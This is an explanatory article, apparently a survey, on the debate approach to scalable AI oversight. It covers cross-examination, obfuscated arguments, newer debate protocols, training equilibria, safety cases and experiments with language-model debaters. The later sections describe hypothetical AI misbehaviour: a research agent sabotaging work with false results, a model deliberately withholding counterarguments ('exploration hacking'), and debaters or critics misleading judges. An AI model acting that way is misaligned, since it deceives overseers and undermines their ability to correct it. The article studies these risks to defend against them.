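The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, and a team loses if its members choose different moves. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can work this out and choose paper. If its members each choose independently at random, they will disagree two times out of three. A single player can randomise, but these teams can't agree on a random move in secret.

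The team thought that debate with cross-examination has no equilibria when described as a formal game, and that training might therefore be unstable. This wouldn't matter on questions where the honest side had a strategy that always won, because neither side could then gain by changing strategy, and the honest strategy would be part of an equilibrium whatever the opponent did. The concern is greatest where the judge makes mistakes and both sides have some chance of winning.

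### Human stand-ins for copies

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates needed a substitute. One substitute was to go back whenever Alice's answer about an earlier statement surprised Bob. The debate returned to that statement, Alice confirmed what she meant, and they replayed the debate from there. Once they finished a debate without going back, Bob had predicted all the answers he needed, as if Alice had committed to them in advance. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

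Another option was to give each debater a partner who left the room. If Bob suspected that Alice had changed her meaning, her partner would read the debate up to the disputed statement and answer Bob's question. Bob's partner would then see this answer and Alice's, and guess which came from Alice's partner. A correct guess would win the debate for Bob. The team hadn't tried this, and a reader pointed out that even a blind guess would be right half the time, so anyone with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge immediately.

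*Writeup* reports that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but it gives no accuracy figures and doesn't claim to have reached the 90% goal. In August 2020, Barnes was still recruiting people to try to beat trained honest debaters by deception (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). Under the plan, judges had five minutes for the final round. If the first recruits found no flaw in the method, the team expected to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

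### What later work did with the idea

Copying is much easier with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that developers can run several copies of a model, or ask one model a question after deleting the earlier messages from its context.

That paper also uses copies to handle random events, which caused trouble in the simulated hurricane example. Alice states the probability of the next event, such as a gust from the west. She then asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of her for another. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more. The gust happens if the result is no higher than the probability she stated. As long as one of the numbers is truly random, so is the result, and Alice can't choose a series of convenient gusts. She could still state a false probability, but Bob can stop the debate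 and have the judge check it. This needs far more human judgements when small errors in the probabilities can greatly change the final result.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for a method without copies. Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. For a calculation of about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. Alice can't change her meaning because she has already written everything down. This method is close to Barnes's original idea, and it works only when the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

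No published experiment appears to have measured how much questioning saved copies of a debater improves human verdicts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and a tool verified their quotes from it. This prevents debaters from misquoting the text, but they can still change what they mean by their own words. In May 2026, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* described the details of debating rules as a less explored part of the research and recommended borrowing from competitive debating.

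## When the flaw exists but the opponent cannot find it

Cross-examination can hold Alice to one meaning, but Bob still has to work out which of her statements is false. Optimal play assumes he can, since it means making the best reply that exists, whereas a real debater can only make the best reply it can compute. In 2020, researchers working on cross-examination concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could exploit this difference on every physics question they had been studying.

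### A mistake that nobody can locate

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither has the computing power to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

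The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, who is honest, says it does. He presents the result of a test for prime numbers, together with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says it doesn't, and she makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and itself.

She picks X so that both debaters think the two claims are about equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one is false. If he could always tell which, he could repeat the question on smaller and smaller ranges until he had factored the number. He can only argue that one of the claims must be wrong because his own proof is sound. Alice can make the same argument against his proof.

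Splitting the claims further doesn't help much, because almost every step in Alice's argument is right, just as every step in Bob's proof is. The judge catches her only by happening to look at a range that contains a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in his proof is some evidence that there isn't one, even though failing to find a factor isn't evidence that none exists. But when they built similar arguments for the physics puzzles, they saw no easy way to find the mistake without looking at every statement.

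They also give a method in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. She asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, because logic counts "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, only the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and if Bob can't tell whether A is true, he can only guess which. Alice can then split each assertion into two in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and Bob guesses right less than 0.1% of the time.

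Alice looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that is probably true if her answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After doing this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily argue for a false answer.

### Why the judge can't just accept or reject

Suppose the judge accepts any argument in which Bob can't name the false step. Alice can then win with the false claim that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors, and with many other false claims that she can break into steps in the same way.

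Suppose instead that the judge rejects any long argument that might contain a hidden flaw. A dishonest Bob can then defeat a long, correct argument by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. Debate could establish only claims supported by arguments short enough for the judge to check in full, and the judge has little need for a debate to check those.

Checking a few steps at random doesn't solve the problem either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a single random check will miss it 99.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

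Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many statements is false, but honest arguments can be like that too, so these features don't reliably distinguish them. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of two honest physics arguments and already had around 30 statements in each with less than half of the tree expanded. Where the two sides still disagreed at the bottom of the tree, the largest gap in their confidence was about 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which the researchers thought was probably asking too much.

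A reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step but worried that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy, without being able to prove it to a layperson.

The same gap between expertise and explanation makes the problem serious for AI systems. A model may reach an answer quickly using concepts it learned from experience, but an argument that a layperson can follow can't use those concepts. Such an argument may be so long and awkward that the model can't find mistakes in it, even if it knows the conclusion is wrong.

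Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. This holds if the argument is small enough, or if it would take many separate flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Later researchers have tried to show exactly which arguments debate can handle.

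### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about that work, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and who tells an AI system to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and combine the results. Since "clear flaws" are a matter of human judgement, the system has to predict what an expert would say about each study.

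The debate has three steps.

1. Alice writes out all the work, including each prediction of what an expert would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Bob can find a false step because he can follow the same instructions and compare his work with Alice's. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most a constant multiple of T × log T steps (log T is about 20 when T is a million), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on both the debater's effort and the judge's. A similar guarantee holds when Alice makes her own plan, as long as she can justify it in steps that people could check.

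The drawback is how much Alice has to write. Suppose she has learned a shortcut that solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a layperson. She must then write out a million steps. If the shortcut draws on patterns from all the text she was trained on, the full explanation may be too long for any computer to produce.

If Alice writes only the 1,000 short steps and then expands just the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but some of the short steps may be claims that neither debater can settle. For example, Alice can assert that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges, and Bob again has to guess which range to dispute.

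*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test Alice. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob reveals the factor. If the copy says it can't tell, that casts doubt on Alice's claim to know the answer for RSA-2048.

For this to work, Bob has to invent problems that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from real ones. Inventing such problems is computationally too hard for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. There is also no agreed way to decide when two problems are similar enough that failing at one should count against a debater on the other.

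### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the shorter, branching form of debate, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The rules, slightly simplified, are as follows.

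1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and she lists the subclaims that settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A computer draws a random set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
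5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. When they reach a claim that a person can judge, the human verdict replaces the random draw.

Alice's gain in each round, which is also Bob's loss, is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability).

The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right".

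To see why obfuscation stops working, suppose Alice gives a false answer that depends on ten subclaims all being true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim 90% and adds that exactly one is false. Every random draw of truth values from Bob's estimates then includes one false subclaim, so Alice's answer always comes out false. This matches the probability Bob gave it, so she gains nothing.

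She now picks a subclaim that the judge can check, and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Before weighting, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If Alice says "too high" instead, the signs reverse and the average is still 0. She can gain only if she knows something about the flaw that Bob's probabilities leave out. The proof deals with this by letting Bob use Alice's abilities in his calculations, so on average she can't tell his probabilities from the truth.

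Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer. When Bob estimates well, this reward is almost all she can get, so she does best by answering correctly.

### Why some true arguments lose

A dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but he says one must be false. An honest Alice can pick any of them, say 90% is too low, and gain 0.1. If she has to break that subclaim into ten more before the judge can check anything, Bob can spread his doubt further and give each one 99%. After three levels he is wrong by only 0.001, so Alice gains little for being right.

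The rules therefore favour arguments that don't depend on every part being correct. They require *stability*, measured by a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. A claim that a majority of studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4, because Bob would have to cast an average of 25% doubt on the supporting studies to overturn the majority.

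With ρ = 4, Bob's error after three levels is still at least 1/64, and Alice can look for the branch where it is largest. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

The method deliberately lets a correct argument lose if it isn't stable enough, because the judge can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. If stability fails, the method rejects some true answers, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain from false ones. In code review, for example, Alice would need enough tests that the code is probably sound even if a few of them prove little.

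The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem, which had failed because of how an earlier preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem still guarantees correct answers only for most questions on average, not for any particular question. It also requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every subclaim that could come up.

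Bob's work can also grow by a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but nobody could run its procedure for building him, because the procedure needs the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something close.

### Checking an argument at random

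Li and colleagues use the same kind of stability but give Bob a simpler job. Suppose an AI system produces a statistical study and a claim that one of the study's assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 relevant papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do, and she marks each paper as supporting the assumption or not.

If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks an entry at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 1/4) of picking a false one.

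If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false entry would overturn the majority, and checking one entry at random would find it only 1 time in 50. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses even if all 50 entries are correct. She could still defend a weaker claim, such as that at least 35 papers support the assumption. Overturning that would take 16 false entries among the 50, so a random check would find one almost a third of the time.

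The general rules are short.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her answer into subclaims, says whether each is true, and shows that together they give her answer.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the answer is to mistakes in the subclaims. If it exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check. Alice wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong.

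Suppose each paper's entry depends on 99 further subclaims, and each of those on 99 more. After three levels there are 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level. He therefore reaches a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

If they run the debate about 190 times and Alice loses if Bob catches her even once, he has about a 95% chance of catching a false answer. The judge checks about 190 claims instead of nearly a million. The table shows how quickly this saving would disappear with more sensitive arguments, if the limit allowed them.

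| What Alice's answer rests on at every level | Fewest false subclaims that overturn it | Chance of catching her in one run | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, with a majority needed | 17 | about 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99, with a majority needed | 1 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 99 of 99, all needed | 1 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last row, checking every claim at the bottom would be quicker. Mathematical proofs are often like this because a single wrong step can invalidate them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest.

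The measure Bob calculates is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A block is any set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Suppose Alice must lie in every subclaim of one block, and she chooses the block at random in a way that keeps the highest chance of any particular subclaim being a lie as low as possible. The sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance. If the lowest she can get it is 1/50, for example, the sensitivity is 50.

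The same calculation also gives Bob's best odds for picking a subclaim. Suppose the assumption also requires one official data set to be genuine. Alice can lie about the data set alone, or about 17 of the 66 papers. If Bob gave all 67 subclaims equal odds, he would check the data set only 1 time in 67. He does better to check it a fifth of the time and a random paper otherwise. He then has about a 1 in 5 chance of finding a lie whichever option Alice chooses, so the sensitivity is about 5.

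The guarantee depends on the judge being consistent. In theory, an honest Alice wins every run because every claim she makes matches the human verdict. But if judges wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, she would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs. Developers could ask several people about each failed claim, or require more than one failure, but either would take more judgements and require judges to be more reliable than they are on many of the questions debate is meant for.

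### What counts as equilibrium

The guarantees differ in whether Bob has to know Alice's strategy. Suppose Alice hides a lie in one of two claims, and Bob may check only one. If she has to choose the claim first and Bob knows her choice, he checks that claim and always wins. If he doesn't know where the lie is, he can only choose at random and win half the time, because neither check works in both cases.

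*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a guarantee of the first kind, a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy, knowing that Bob, the follower, will make the best response to it. For every dishonest strategy Alice could choose, Bob has a response that keeps her from gaining from it. But he may need different probabilities for different strategies, so he has to adapt if Alice changes hers during training.

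Li and colleagues aim to make honesty a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. Bob uses the same method to choose subclaims whatever strategy Alice uses. If her answer is false, he will almost certainly catch her over repeated runs. No strategy of his can beat her if her answer is true and she can support it stably. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, which they expect to make training more stable.

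The random method is not quite dominant in a single run, though, because a Bob who happened to know where the lie was would do better to choose it than to pick at random. After enough runs, the random method wins almost every time, so he would gain almost nothing by abandoning it.

The table compares the protocols.

| | What honest debaters must be able to do | Arguments that don't work | Guarantee against false answers |
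|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | Write out or repeat every step that a person could check | Those too long to write out | One honest strategy works against any opponent |
| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Alice answers every subclaim; Bob gives probabilities she can't improve on | Those that a few mistakes could overturn | For every Alice there is a Bob who stops her profiting on average |
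| Li and colleagues | Alice answers every subclaim; Bob calculates which to check | Those that a few mistakes could overturn | Bob's one method catches any false answer if they repeat the debate enough |

### A limit on what better rules can do

Li and colleagues also prove that changing the rules won't bring much improvement unless researchers drop one of the theory's basic assumptions. Take an argument with d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step. Suppose that Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole tree. To be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, they must together obtain at least

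(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgements. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, this is 58. The 190 runs in the example aren't far above it, and the gap stays modest as arguments get deeper, because both numbers grow with ρᵈ.

The proof puts false claims where the checker is least likely to look. Any plan for asking questions covers some claims more often than others. If the argument is sensitive enough, there is always a set of rarely checked claims that would overturn the conclusion if all of them were false. Unless Bob or the judge asks about one of them, the case where they are all true looks identical to the case where they are all false.

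The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgements as well as the judge's own answers, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate. In that method the judge may need to check only one claim, but the debaters go through the whole tree themselves, which in the three-level example means nearly a million claims.

The result supports Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that random checking works for small or robust arguments, and that debaters may have no much better method for other arguments. But it assumes that human judgement is a black box. Bob and the judge can't work out what a person would say about a claim from how human judgement operates, so they can find out only by asking, or by making a prediction that counts as asking. The proof also assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different. If 99 subclaims all rested on one fact, a single question would settle them.

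In ordinary complexity theory, a checker can often do much better because it can inspect the program behind an answer. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for people, since it would mean more or less reading the code of human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption could help, or whether Bob could exploit things that Alice can't compute. Human answers do have some regularity, since someone who objects to a flaw in one study will probably object to the same flaw in another. No theorem yet shows how to use such regularities safely in debate.

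### Less reading, and no opponent

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the number of bits of a debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, for any question that a debate of polynomial length can settle. Alice writes out even the judge's own reasoning about the debate, so the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge has to read at least about that many bits.

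However, they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Under that assumption, their result shows that reading need not take the most effort. It doesn't show how a Bob with limited computing power would know which step to point to.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove Bob and require a single AI system to convince a verifier that it has carried out a task correctly, including the parts that depend on human judgement. They object that debate assumes the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In the original proposal, the rewards were supposed to produce this truthfulness, but the proofs do rely on an honest side, so the objection is reasonable.

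Earlier work showed that this is impossible in general. If changing any one judgement changes the result, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* tasks, where the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. For example, if a wrong result requires errors in more than 5% of the judgements, checking 59 at random will find at least one of those errors with a probability of about 95%.

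The verifier must also check that these were the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. Otherwise, Alice could correctly answer the wrong questions. Chen and colleagues have the system send a *checksum* before the verifier chooses what to inspect. This short summary limits how the system can later change its records.

Their restriction is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues show that robust tasks have low fractional block sensitivity, although each method covers some tasks the other doesn't. Both still have difficulty with arguments that fail because of one mistake. Chen and colleagues can avoid the restriction, and need only one question, if the human answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which is a simple algebraic formula. They present this as a first step towards judgements that a simple model could learn, but there is no particular reason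 to think people's judgements follow such a formula.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the method for robust tasks more efficient with an idea that resembles cross-examination. The verifier saves the system's state, asks about one part of its records, then restores that state and asks about another part. Like the saved copies of Alice, the system can't adjust its second answer to match the first. The guarantee would fail if the system could store notes outside the saved state.

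In a test, Guan and colleagues replaced human judgement with a classifier of handwritten digits like the one in the original debate experiment. The tasks used up to 67 million of the classifier's answers, and the verifier needed about 76 of them. Verification was faster than doing the whole calculation only for tasks that used around seven million answers or more, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The researchers had built the tasks to be robust, so the test measures how much work it takes to check such tasks. It doesn't show how many real questions can be put into that form.

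## Whether training reaches the equilibrium, and how judges fare on the way

The guarantees for these protocols apply to debaters that already play well. Real training ends after a limited number of games, when each debater could probably still do a little better by changing its strategy. How honest the debaters are at that point depends on how much they lose by lying.

### How many lies fit near an equilibrium

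In an *approximate equilibrium*, neither debater can raise its chance of winning by more than some small amount ε by changing strategy alone. Suppose that against a well-trained Bob, Alice's chance of winning is m points lower with a false answer than with a true one. If she lies on a share q of questions, she would gain q × m by always telling the truth. She can therefore lie on a share of up to

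q = ε / m

and still be within ε of her best strategy. The table sets ε at 1 percentage point and uses invented costs of lying.

| How much a lie lowers Alice's chance of winning | Largest share of lies within 1 point of her best strategy |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 10% |
| 2 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 100% |

The top row matches the earlier example, in which a true answer wins 60% of the time against a Bob who searches for flaws and a false one wins 20%. At an exact equilibrium, Alice never lies in any of these cases. One point away from equilibrium, she may lie on every question if her lies are almost as convincing as the truth. The one-point limit is also an average across questions, so she can lie mostly where lying reduces her chance of winning least, probably on the questions the judge finds hardest.

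Training may also reach an honest equilibrium and then leave it if debaters forget how to answer lies, as Irving and colleagues feared. This might happen in the same example if we change one number so that Bob gains nothing by searching a true answer for flaws.

| Alice's chance of winning | Bob searches for flaws | Bob praises his own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers truly** | 60% | 60% |
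| **Alice answers falsely** | 20% | 90% |

While Alice is honest, Bob gets the same reward whether or not he searches, so nothing in training preserves his skill at searching. If he still searches in half of the debates, Alice wins 55% of the time when she lies, but she does better by being honest. If he searches in only 40% of them, she wins 62% of the time when she lies, so she begins to lie. Bob then relearns how to search, Alice becomes honest again, and the cycle can restart. Developers who stopped training during an honest phase would think the training had worked.

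### What a developer would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent trained through debate that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The developers would have to defend four claims.

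1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the share of mistakes stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because the developers keep training the system with debates about its answers and actions.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

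The first claim is demanding because it requires an approximate global equilibrium, in which even a completely different way of debating would gain a debater very little reward. A *local* equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes in a debater's behaviour.

The second claim depends on conditions discussed in earlier sections, such as debaters being able to find the flaws in each other's arguments. It also requires that human judges not keep making the same kind of mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a systematic one.

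For the fourth claim, the developers assume that the system chose each remaining mistake to do as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and gets 0.1% of them wrong, they have to show that ten acts of deliberate sabotage couldn't do unacceptable damage. They could plausibly show this for an isolated data centre, but not where a single action could cause a disaster. The developers also hold several debates about the research paper and use it only if it passes them all.

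To establish the first claim, the developers need to show that good debaters of realistic size exist, that training has stopped improving the debaters they have, and that it hasn't stopped at a poor local equilibrium. A proof about the protocol could show that good debaters exist. If rewards level off and the answers look reasonable, that would be evidence that training has stopped improving the current debaters.

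Buhl and colleagues offer much less on the last point, and acknowledge that they have no good evidence against training getting stuck. Fast methods can find the equilibrium of a leader–follower game small enough to write out as a table, but a debate in ordinary language has too many strategies to list. Learning to turn knowledge from experience into arguments that a judge can follow might also take too long.

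### Arguments that training never tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so it can't strengthen an argument that the model never makes. Suppose Bob could expose one of Alice's lies with an argument that he produces once in a million debates. In 100,000 debates, that argument has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, Alice keeps lying and Bob keeps losing, so their rewards level off as they would at a real equilibrium.

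A model might also withhold such an argument on purpose, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues consider a model that avoids certain good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. Since one model plays both sides, it could avoid making an argument as Bob that would expose it as Alice. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could settle on the wrong behavior, though they call that view mostly a hunch.

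One proposed test of whether training has reached the equilibrium is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward falls a lot, Bob had better arguments that earlier training hadn't found. Developers could also take many samples from a model they trust, keep the best ones, and estimate how much reward further exploration would bring. A third proposal is to train a separate model to predict that reward.

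Buhl and colleagues prefer these tests to looking directly for hidden intentions, because whether a model has passed up reward is a much clearer question than whether it is scheming. But they don't yet know how to answer it reliably. For instance, a Bob who withholds an argument in ordinary training might keep withholding it when developers train him against a fixed Alice.

Exploration helps only if the judge rewards good arguments. If the judge has weaknesses, debaters who search more thoroughly will find better ways to exploit them. Experiments can show which effect is stronger for a particular judge, and the answer may change as the debaters get better at winning.

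### Nearly optimal play with a few pixels

The experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues came closest to optimal play because the players searched for good moves instead of learning them. Before revealing a pixel, each player simulated 10,000 ways the game might continue and compared them by the judge's output at the end. The researchers trained the judge on random pixels beforehand and then left it unchanged. Training it together with the players would have required knowing the right answers during the game, which debate is meant to avoid.

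| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge names the digit from random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest player wins, liar doesn't name a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest player wins, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is impressive but slightly misleading, because the judge chose from ten digits with random pixels but only between the two digits the players had named in the bottom row. In the middle row it again chose from ten, and the improvement over random pixels was 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, which is still a clear advantage for honesty against a strong opponent.

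The liar won mostly on a few digits, where it could often pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could have ruled out an 8 by showing a dark gap where the 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it. On the 11% of images where the liar won with six pixels, a player free to choose a side would have done better to lie. Better search wouldn't make honesty the winning strategy on these images, because the players were already close to optimal.

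Researchers can't search through natural-language debates this thoroughly. Most studies of such debates have instead used people or existing models as debaters and measured whether they helped a judge.

### Debaters that nobody trained to win

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the debater has no opponent but the judge can often ask questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate gave better results than consultancy when skilled humans debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, attribute many of the judges' mistakes under consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

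Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate if researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, because the judge then hears only the case for a wrong answer in half of the sessions, while a debate judge always hears someone defend the right one. Debate has a further advantage when the judge can't see the source text. An opponent can supply a missing quotation, which helps the judge even if neither side reasons well. In Parrish and colleagues' studies of short debates, where judges had some time to read the story, the arguments didn't help.

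In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did somewhat better than consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a fairer test. A proposer wrote its own solution to a problem, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued for the same solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, and the judge could see the whole problem.

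The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a solver works out a rule from a few example grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge separately on its "right" and "wrong" verdicts, using

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and averaged the two scores. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70%, but scores only 41% on this measure because it never finds a wrong one.

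| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |

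Debate helped in three of the five pairings. With a simpler judge prompt, the 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. In these three pairings, debate mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge approved, by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

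The debaters in all five pairings solved more problems than their judges, but only some pairings benefited from debate. Elasky and colleagues found that in those pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had said. With the gpt-oss models, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge. The judge had checked the solution in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% after a critic joined, when it tended to summarise the two opinions instead of testing them.

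We can't tell which condition matters more, because there are only five pairings and the two conditions were present or absent together. Still, the pattern suggests that before using debate, developers could measure whether the critic knows something the judge doesn't, and whether the judge will verify it.

The rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether or not they read past the opening statements. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming tasks, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more text or computing.

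These results are good evidence that a competent critic can improve a judge's verdicts when the judge sees all the evidence. They are weaker evidence about equilibrium, because the critic could agree with the proposer, both could win, and neither had learned from earlier verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge largely adopted the critic's opinion. That trust is useful while the critic is trying to be right, but a critic trained to win might use it to mislead the judge.

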